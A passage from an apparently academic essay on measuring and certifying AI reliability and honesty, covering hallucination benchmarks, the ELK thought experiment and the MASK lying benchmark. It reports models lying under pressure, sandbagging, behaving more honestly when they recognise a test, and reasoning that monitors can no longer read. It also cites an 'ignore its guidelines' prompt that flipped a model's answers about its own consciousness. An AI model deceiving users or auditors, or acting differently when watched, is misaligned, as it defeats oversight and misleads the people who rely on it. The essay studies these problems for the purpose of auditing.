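The choice of questions affects both measures. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the exam is not a sample of what people ask. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter little to someone typing a question about painkillers. The models also compare better with people than the exam's purpose suggests. People working without tools got only 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that more than one person in four got wrong.

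Kelly and colleagues also count a refusal to answer as a failure. If refusals and answers cut off by a length limit counted as correct instead, Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%. Refusals belong in neither part of Goldman's ratio, because a source that declines to answer gives the user nothing to believe.

### Knowing less and being more reliable

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a different test, *AA-Omniscience*, in which refusals are central. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Their company, Artificial Analysis, tests AI models independently of the developers. In October 2026 it released a new version without the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

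Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, alongside a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it did not get right. So a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

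Models differ widely on this measure. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both set to reason as much as possible before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. Rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the model before it.

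Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions. System A gets 60 right and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. System B gets 50 right and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. Neither gives partly right answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 23.6 | 2 |
| No answer | 16.4 | 48 |
| Share of answers given that are true | 72% | 96% |

More generally, if *c* is a system's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate:

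share of answers given that are true = *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*(1 − *c*))

Someone who believes whatever System B tells her will be right 96% of the time, compared with 72% for System A, so B is the more reliable informant on Goldman's ratio. A ranking by accuracy alone would put A first, because A answers more questions correctly.

But a low hallucination rate is not enough to make a good informant. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results, a very small model ranked first with a rate of 1%. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 0%. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) connects this to two older distinctions. Goldman distinguished error (having false beliefs) from ignorance (lacking true ones), and Don Fallis distinguished a source's reliability from its power, the range of true answers it can provide. In Fallis's terms, System B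 has more reliability but less power.

How to weigh right answers against wrong ones depends on how much harm a false belief does. If each right answer counts as a gain of 1 and each wrong answer as a loss of *w*, System A scores 60 − 23.6*w* and System B scores 50 − 2*w*, so B is better whenever *w* is more than about 0.46. The value of *w* may be lower than that for someone brainstorming names for a café, but it is far higher for someone combining drugs.

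A user who filters answers as well as Iizuka's did can get as high a share of true beliefs from System A as a trusting user gets from System B. If she accepts 90% of System A's right answers and only 10% of its wrong ones, roughly 96% of her beliefs are true.

The net score on *AA-Omniscience* rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores questions the model doesn't attempt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and about 87% of its definite answers were true. The highest-ranked model would therefore fall below a 90% threshold on these questions, which were chosen to be difficult.

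### Figures that cannot be compared

Comparing hallucination rates requires knowing how each was measured. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and the company changed the number within hours. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and how testers run it. Such variation cannot explain the gap between 4.2% and the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra days later. The size of the gap suggests that the two rates are based on different questions or different outcomes, and "hallucination rate" has no standard definition that would settle which is right.

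The answer key can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very difficult questions on many academic subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score only 84%. A model that scored 95 out of 99 would have to match at least 12 of the faulty answers, which would be reason to suspect that it had been exposed to the key.

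### Humphreys's objection from rare but serious errors

None of these measures accounts for how serious an error is. In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that this makes reliabilism the wrong theory for neural networks, pointing to what he called "statistically insignificant but serious errors". For example, a face-recognition program might correctly identify thousands of suspects and then place an innocent person at the scene of a murder. That error would hardly affect its accuracy, but Humphreys thought that a sufficiently terrible mistake can show that a source does not really know what it is talking about, however good its record.

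Durán illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from the Ariane 4. The software reserved too little memory to store the new rocket's horizontal velocity, and the rocket went off course. Because the software had worked on every earlier flight, its success rate was still excellent after the explosion, but nobody would have used it on the next Ariane 5.

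In his 2025 reply, Durán agrees that the problem is real but denies that a single serious error always shows that a system is unreliable. His answer depends on the kind of error:

- If the error was random, it was bad luck, and people may go on regarding the system as reliable. To find out, they run it again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic.
- If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the system.
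- If people judged the system by the wrong reliability indicator, they should switch to a better one as soon as it is available to them.
- If an indicator was missing altogether, experts and the wider community have to notice. A program called NarxCare marked a patient as a likely drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Her doctors could have discovered this by checking her medical history.

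Durán admits that these conditions probably won't cover every case. Nobody can rerun a rocket launch, and checking every output by hand would defeat the purpose of having the system. He also suspects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide.

The test for random errors works less well for language models than for ordinary programs. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question wrongly 30% of the time, at random, and always with the same wrong answer. A user who gets this answer and asks again has a 70% chance of a correct reply, and may think the first answer was just bad luck. But the company that runs the chatbot can expect a stable error rate of about 300 wrong answers for every 1,000 people who ask.

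Durán's treatment of changed conditions is more convincing, and Buijsman's argument helps to explain why. The guidance software was reliable for Ariane 4's flight paths but not for Ariane 5's. The error looked rare only because nearly all the earlier flights had followed Ariane 4's paths. For the next Ariane 5 launch, the relevant success rate was close to zero. A reliabilist can therefore agree with Humphreys that one failure may be enough to withdraw trust, when it reveals that the earlier successes came under different conditions.

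That leaves errors that are both rare and serious within a single range. If a system is wrong about one drug combination in a million and the error is fatal, the reliabilist has to say a belief based on the system's answer is very well justified. This seems acceptable, since the same is true of beliefs based on a careful pharmacist's advice. The severity of the error is a reason to double-check before acting, or to set a separate limit for dangerous errors, as Schmidt and Blatt suggested. Humphreys's objection is stronger against certifying systems by a single percentage than against reliabilism itself.

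### How many trials a low error rate requires

Rare errors are also hard to find. If a system errs at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, that chance is about 5%. So a tester who sees no errors in 3,000 trials can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* trials with no errors is 3 ÷ *n*.

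| Trials without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Errors a day this still allows, at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. If an expert needs five minutes to check an answer, three million trials would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. A large company or a government could pay for this, so it is feasible to detect such a low rate, though not for a patient or a single hospital.

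The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions are not independent trials, and the result does not carry over to real use if the system behaves differently when it is being tested.

A random sample can also miss a small range of questions on which the system does very badly. Suppose one health question in 1,000 comes from someone with a rare kidney disease, and a chatbot gets half of these questions wrong and all others right. If it answers a million health questions a day, it makes 500 errors a day. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen questions would include only about three from such patients, and would have a 22% chance of revealing no errors. A tester who asked 300 such questions would find about 150 errors, but only if she thought to test for that disease.

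## Auditing honesty and certifying a system

An accuracy test covers only questions with an answer key. Nobody has a key for the system that predicts what drugs will do over 20 years, and even a large sample can miss a small group of questions that a system answers badly. In both cases, it would help to know whether the system is honest. If it is, and what it internally represents as true is true, its answers are true even where nobody can check them.

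Honesty is harder to audit than accuracy. An auditor can check whether a chatbot is right about ibuprofen by comparing its answer with a pharmacology reference. To check whether the chatbot is honest, she has to compare the answer with something inside the model, which consists of billions of unlabelled numbers.

### Truthful AI and honest AI

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three properties. A system is truthful, or accurate, if what it says is true, honest if it says only what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. The neighbour who gave sincere but wrong advice about ibuprofen was honest but deluded, while the shop assistant said something true but was dishonest.

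Evans and colleagues recommend that standards for AI require truthfulness, not just honesty. One reason is that it is unclear what beliefs a language model has, if any. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might make it so hard to interpret that nobody could show it had lied. It can also be unclear whose beliefs count. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false, and an AI service with many connected parts could mislead people in the same way.

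They also describe "strategic delusion". If a system benefits from saying something false, it can satisfy a rule of honesty either by telling the truth or by believing the falsehood. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot both for recommending the company's painkiller and for passing honesty checks. Training might then produce a chatbot that internally represents the painkiller as safer than it is, and that chatbot would pass an honesty audit.

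Evans and colleagues therefore want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. An auditor can apply this standard without looking inside the model, but still needs some way to judge how likely a statement is to be false, so the standard is least helpful with questions like the 20-year predictions. Evans and colleagues accept that certifying honesty could be one part of a wider standard.

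A reliabilist can agree with putting truthfulness first, and value honesty mainly as evidence about the answers that nobody can check.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to show why honesty is hard to train. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. The system predicts what the camera would show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted images look good to people. Some plans would look good only because someone had tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake. To predict those images correctly, the system must in some way represent the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the system to report what it represents.

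The developers could add a "reporter", a part of the system that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the vault and puts it into human terms.
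- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

If a thief covers the camera and takes the diamond, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the tampering is invisible, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The training cases include no invisible tampering, because nobody could label such cases correctly, so the two reporters get identical scores. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

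Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the system's own model of the world. A sufficiently capable system with enough information is then honest exactly when its answers are true, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty on the training questions, but that honesty may not carry over to other questions. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system ends up giving the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a method that rewards only behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system.

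This does not show that dishonest systems are likely. Training might still tend to produce direct translators, for instance because translating is simpler than simulating a person. The proof also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

### What the two accounts imply about the human simulator

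Imagine 1,000 nights at the vault. On 950 of them the camera shows what happened, and on the other 50 a thief takes the diamond without any visible sign. If the predictor represents every night correctly, the direct translator is right on all 1,000 nights and the human simulator is right on 950, or 95%.

On the account of detectability in principle, the human simulator is a reliable source if the required accuracy is 90%. Its accuracy is detectable because someone could open the vault each morning and examine the diamond. Its dishonesty doesn't change this. But if it is evaluated only on nights with invisible thefts, the simulator is never right. An owner who bought the system to detect thefts should therefore ask how accurate it is on nights with thefts, not on all nights.

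Evaluator-relative reliability depends on what the evaluator does with the answers. The human simulator gives the owner the answers she would have reached from the video anyway, so she believes all of them, true or false. In the formula for monitoring, *a* and *f* are both 100%. Of her beliefs, 95% are true, the same as if she had no reporter. A guard with a hidden scale under the diamond might detect 40 of the 50 thefts. He would reject the reporter's false answers on those nights, leaving him with 950 true beliefs and 10 false ones, or 99% true. If the bar for reliability were 98%, the human simulator would be reliable for the guard but not for the owner.

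A human simulator can still be useful to people who know less than the person it simulates. For example, the woman who asked about ibuprofen would learn a lot from a chatbot that answers every question about drugs as a panel of pharmacologists would. The pharmacologists would learn nothing from it, and it would repeat their shared mistakes to everyone.

An auditor can sometimes tell the two reporters apart. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical camera images, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can give different ones. An auditor could create such a pair by secretly swapping the diamond for a fake. This works only where she can arrange or check facts hidden from the person being simulated. If the developers then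 train the reporter on her results, it may learn to simulate her instead.

### Comparing what a model says with and without pressure

Auditors of real language models often treat a model's answers to neutral questions as a stand-in for its beliefs. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 examples in which a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. They also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two related questions for yes-or-no questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise they count a lie whenever the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answer.

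"The MASK Benchmark" tested 30 models and found that most lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power gave more true answers to neutral questions (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A high accuracy score is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), the best models avoided lying in about 96% of examples. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 95.4%, the same as the best of the company's earlier models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found honest responses in 88.3% of cases for gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for the other models it tested. Its figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's, because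 it counts only honest responses, while the leaderboard counts everything except lies.

The way the leaderboard counts answers also makes high scores look better than they are. According to Scale AI, models evade the question or show no clear belief in roughly 25 to 35% of cases. The score counts these cases the same as honest answers, so a model with no consistent beliefs would score 100%. A model that lies in 5 cases out of 100, evades or has no clear belief in 30, and is honest in 65 would score 95%, even though it lied in about 7% of the 70 cases where it had a clear belief and gave a clear answer.

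Another problem is that a language model does the grading. In a check of 150 examples, it agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. Its mistakes mattered less when models lied in half the examples, but if a model lies in only 4%, they could outnumber the lies. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector of AI misbehaviour, shows that some cases are also hard to classify. The detector raised 13 false alarms about models that continued a user's draft. In 11 of them, the model had extended a false claim already in the draft, such as the claim that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. The reference grader had decided that the model did not commit itself to the claim, though people disagree about whether a ghostwriter in the same position lies.

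MASK's definition of belief has a more basic weakness because it compares one output with another. A human simulator could pass by giving the evaluator's mistaken conclusion both under neutral questioning and under pressure. So could a model with a strategic delusion. The method can detect a model that changes its answer, but not one that gives the same false answer every time. It also doesn't cover models that mislead by withholding information. The evidence is strongest in the 27% of leaderboard examples where the prompt supplies the facts, because the auditor then knows what information the model has.

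Honesty on these questions may not carry over to other tasks. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models that also played a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players, and found no significant link between a model's honesty score and how often it won as an impostor. But a sample of 12 models can reveal only a strong link, and winning takes skill as well as willingness to deceive.

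### Reading a model's internal states

Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for signs of what it represents as true. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for many statements they know to be true or false, then train a small program, called a classifier, to tell the two groups apart. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that such classifiers ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time for one model and 99% for another.

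It is less clear what the classifiers detect. True statements also tend to be more coherent and more likely to occur in ordinary text, and the paper warns that the classifiers may track these features instead of belief. The problem of the two reporters also arises here. People choose and label the statements, so the statements labelled "true" are the ones people consider true. An auditor therefore cannot tell from high accuracy on these statements whether a classifier has learned "true" or "what people consider true", and only the first would help with questions that people get wrong.

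Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when dishonest answers are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of dishonest answers and 5% of honest ones, and one answer in 100 is dishonest. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 dishonest ones and 495 honest ones, so about 15% of the flagged answers are dishonest. An auditor could use the flags to decide which answers to investigate, but a flag alone isn't enough to conclude that a model lied.

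Researchers can also test the effect of changing a model's activations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), shifting them in a direction associated with honesty raised one model's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction affects the model's output. The improvement was smaller in situations, such as requests for made-up statistics, that were unlike those used to find the direction.

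### Asking the model about itself

An auditor might ask a model whether it lied. Ren and colleagues report that models often acknowledge their lies afterwards. Developers can also train a model to end each answer with a statement that admits any faults, such as an invented source or a skipped step. If they reward the statement only for accuracy and never penalise the model for what it admits, the model has less to gain from hiding a fault.

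However, the graders can reward only the admissions they can check. If they can detect 80 of every 100 faults, a model that admits only those 80 gets a perfect score, and so does a model that admits all 100, if the graders accept the 20 admissions they can't check. Training on admissions therefore has the same weakness as training the reporter in the vault.

Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a model's report about itself as evidence. The reference condition is that the word "I" in the report must refer to the system that produced it. The causation condition is that the state being reported must help produce the report. You learn nothing about today's weather from an old recording of someone saying that it is raining, however sincere the speaker was. To test causation, an auditor asks whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

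Šekrst applied these conditions to small models' statements about their own consciousness. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, a version of the model OLMo 2 described a human day, with birdsong and walks by a river, in 24 of 25 attempts. When asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. Telling it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly reversed the result, and it answered yes in 19 of 25 attempts.

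Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in one collection of 383 billion word fragments used to train earlier models, but it occurs about 2,664 times per billion fragments in the example dialogues used to train OLMo 2 to answer questions. The people who later compared the model's answers could see only the text, not any internal state behind it. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained claims to be conscious.

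The largest model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the behaviour may not be typical of leading chatbots. Even when we know where a phrase came from, an internal state could still contribute to it, since people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. Šekrst replies that, for people, we have independent evidence that their reports depend on their states.

The causation condition requires a statement to depend on the fact it reports, which Goldman's ratio does not. If a chatbot ends every answer with "I did not invent any sources" and invents sources in 20 answers out of 1,000, the statement is true 98% of the time. But it also appears in those 20 answers, so it cannot help anyone find them. A reader who uses it to decide which answers to trust is in the same position as the driver who never checked her fuel gauge.

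An auditor can directly test whether some reports are caused by the facts they describe. Suppose a chatbot reports that it searched a drug database before answering. The auditor can make the search fail in half of a set of otherwise identical conversations and see whether the report changes. Nobody knows how to run the same test for consciousness, so reports about it are much harder to assess.

### What outside auditors can see

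The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats auditing before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring during use and investigating incidents. What an outside auditor can learn about a system's honesty depends on how much access the developer gives her.

| What the auditor can examine | What she can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Compare answers under pressure with neutral answers | A falsehood that the model tells consistently |
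| Written reasoning as well | Look for plans to mislead | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Activations as well | Train classifiers and alter internal states | Falsehoods that the model represents as true |
| Training data and earlier versions as well | Trace where the model learned to say something | Effects of training that she does not think to look for |

Šekrst could trace the denials only because the models' developers had published their training data and intermediate versions. Outsiders cannot do this for the leading chatbots.

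Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors often read it for signs of misbehaviour, but it is becoming a weaker guide. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

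Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentions that it may be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Honesty benchmarks may be easy to recognise as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses MASK's prompts as examples of test-like text and contrasts them with messages from real users.

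An audit could greatly overstate a model's honesty if the model is more honest when it recognises a test. For example, a model might be honest 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, it scores about 93%, but users who ask ordinary questions get honest answers only 70% of the time. Auditors can reduce the gap by using questions from real conversations, although they then have less control over what they are testing.

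Auditors also need to know whether their own methods work. They can test them in an auditing game, in which one team builds models with a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Unlike auditors of ordinary models, the organisers of such a game know the right answer. But a method that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise by themselves during training.

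### Dividing the work of assessment

A patient can't carry out any of these audits and would struggle to choose an expert to do so for her. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose that certifiers, which are institutions with recognised standards, assess systems and report their findings to everyone else. Other experts would scrutinise the certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt expect people to be justified in trusting certifiers mainly in liberal democracies, where critics are free to expose misconduct.

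To do this, certifiers need information from the developers, which Schmidt and Blatt call the "construction model". It lists the main design choices, the system's parts and how they work together, the problems the developers foresee, and what they have done about them. It need not explain every calculation, but it should be enough for the certifier to know what kinds of error to look for. In some cases certifiers should also run something like a clinical trial. Schmidt and Blatt also want them to certify users' training, so a police force would need a certificate for its officers' training with the rescue robot as well as one for the radiation map.

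In Craig's terms, a certificate is a recommendation, so it is useful only if the certifier has detected the system's reliability. A certifier who relies on the developer's own test results adds little to them.

Views differ on which properties certifiers should look for. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) bases trust on competence, openness to being proved wrong, and good intellectual conduct. It also cites Goldman for the view that a system need not understand the truth if it reliably tracks it. If that is right, a certificate for questions about common drugs could rest on measured accuracy alone. Evidence of honesty would matter more for questions on which nobody can measure accuracy.

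### When a certificate becomes a target

Certification gives developers a reason to make their systems pass the test, whether or not the systems are honest. Suppose that 60 of 100 systems are honest, and that 57 of these pass the test, along with 4 of the 40 dishonest ones. About 93% of the certified systems are then honest. If hospitals begin to buy only certified systems, developers will train their systems to pass. If 24 of the dishonest systems then pass the same test instead of 4, only about 70% of the certified systems will be honest.

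Developers could game honesty tests in several ways. They could make their models harder to interpret, as Evans and colleagues warn, or train them to be evasive, which raises the MASK score. Scale AI ranks models on 500 private examples so that developers cannot train on the exact questions, but they could still train on similar ones until the model learns what such tests reward.

A chatbot could also pass an expert's audit while misleading other people. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational system can adapt to each user, telling the truth to those who know a subject and lying to those who know least. Pharmacologists who phrased their questions as experts would find such a chatbot honest, so certifiers would have to ask some of their questions the way a worried patient would.

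Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge whether AI statements are true, and use them for censorship or propaganda. Strict certification can also be so expensive that fewer developers take part, which leaves more systems outside the standard.

### What a certificate should include

The two accounts of a reliable source call for different certificates. A certificate based on detectability in principle reports how often the system's answers are true, while one based on the evaluator-relative account reports how often particular users end up with true beliefs.

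| | Detectability in principle | Evaluator-relative reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Users | None in particular, but the certifier must explain how to read the answers | Which users, with what training and other sources of information |
| Questions | The range, with a separate rate for each part where accuracy differs | The range, and the mix of questions that these users ask |
| Result | Share of answers that are true | Share of the users' beliefs that are true |
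| Version and date | The version of the system and when the certifier tested it | The same, and when the users had their training |
| Means | A test that an unreliable system would usually fail | A trial in which these users read the answers and form beliefs |

For the chatbot that correctly answered 95 of 100 questions about drug interactions, a certificate of the first kind might read: "Version 4, tested in November 2026 against pharmacology references, answered 95% of questions about common drugs correctly." The woman who misread some of the answers formed only 75 true beliefs. If a trial found the same result for most people without medical training, an evaluator-relative certificate would give 75% for them and a separate figure for pharmacists. A hospital choosing a system for its pharmacists and a health ministry choosing one for the public would need different figures from that certificate.

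Both certificates need a version because developers can change a system without changing its name. The steering experiment raised a model's honesty score by almost 28 percentage points without replacing the model, and an equally small intervention might lower it. The certificates also need a date because the evidence can change even when the system does not. By September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", and its August risk report had already explained that recent incidents had made the company less certain.

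How a system was tested matters most when the claim is about honesty. "This system is honest" could mean that its answers stayed the same under pressure, that a classifier found no sign of deception, or that its reports changed when an auditor changed the facts they described. A system could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A certifier should therefore name the test and the access the auditors had. She should also list the questions whose answers nobody could check, because a human simulator would do as well as an honest system on all the others.

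Publishing a certificate can also change whether a system is reliable on the evaluator-relative account, because it gives users new information. It makes no difference on the account of detectability in principle. Suppose a certificate states that the chatbot is right about common drugs 95% of the time but about rare ones only 60%. A patient who reads this and looks up which group her drug belongs to can ignore the answers about rare drugs, as the expert ignored labels on unfamiliar images. The chatbot may then become a reliable source for her, although its answers haven't changed. The certifier would have to repeat the trial with people who had read the certificate to find out whether the warning works.
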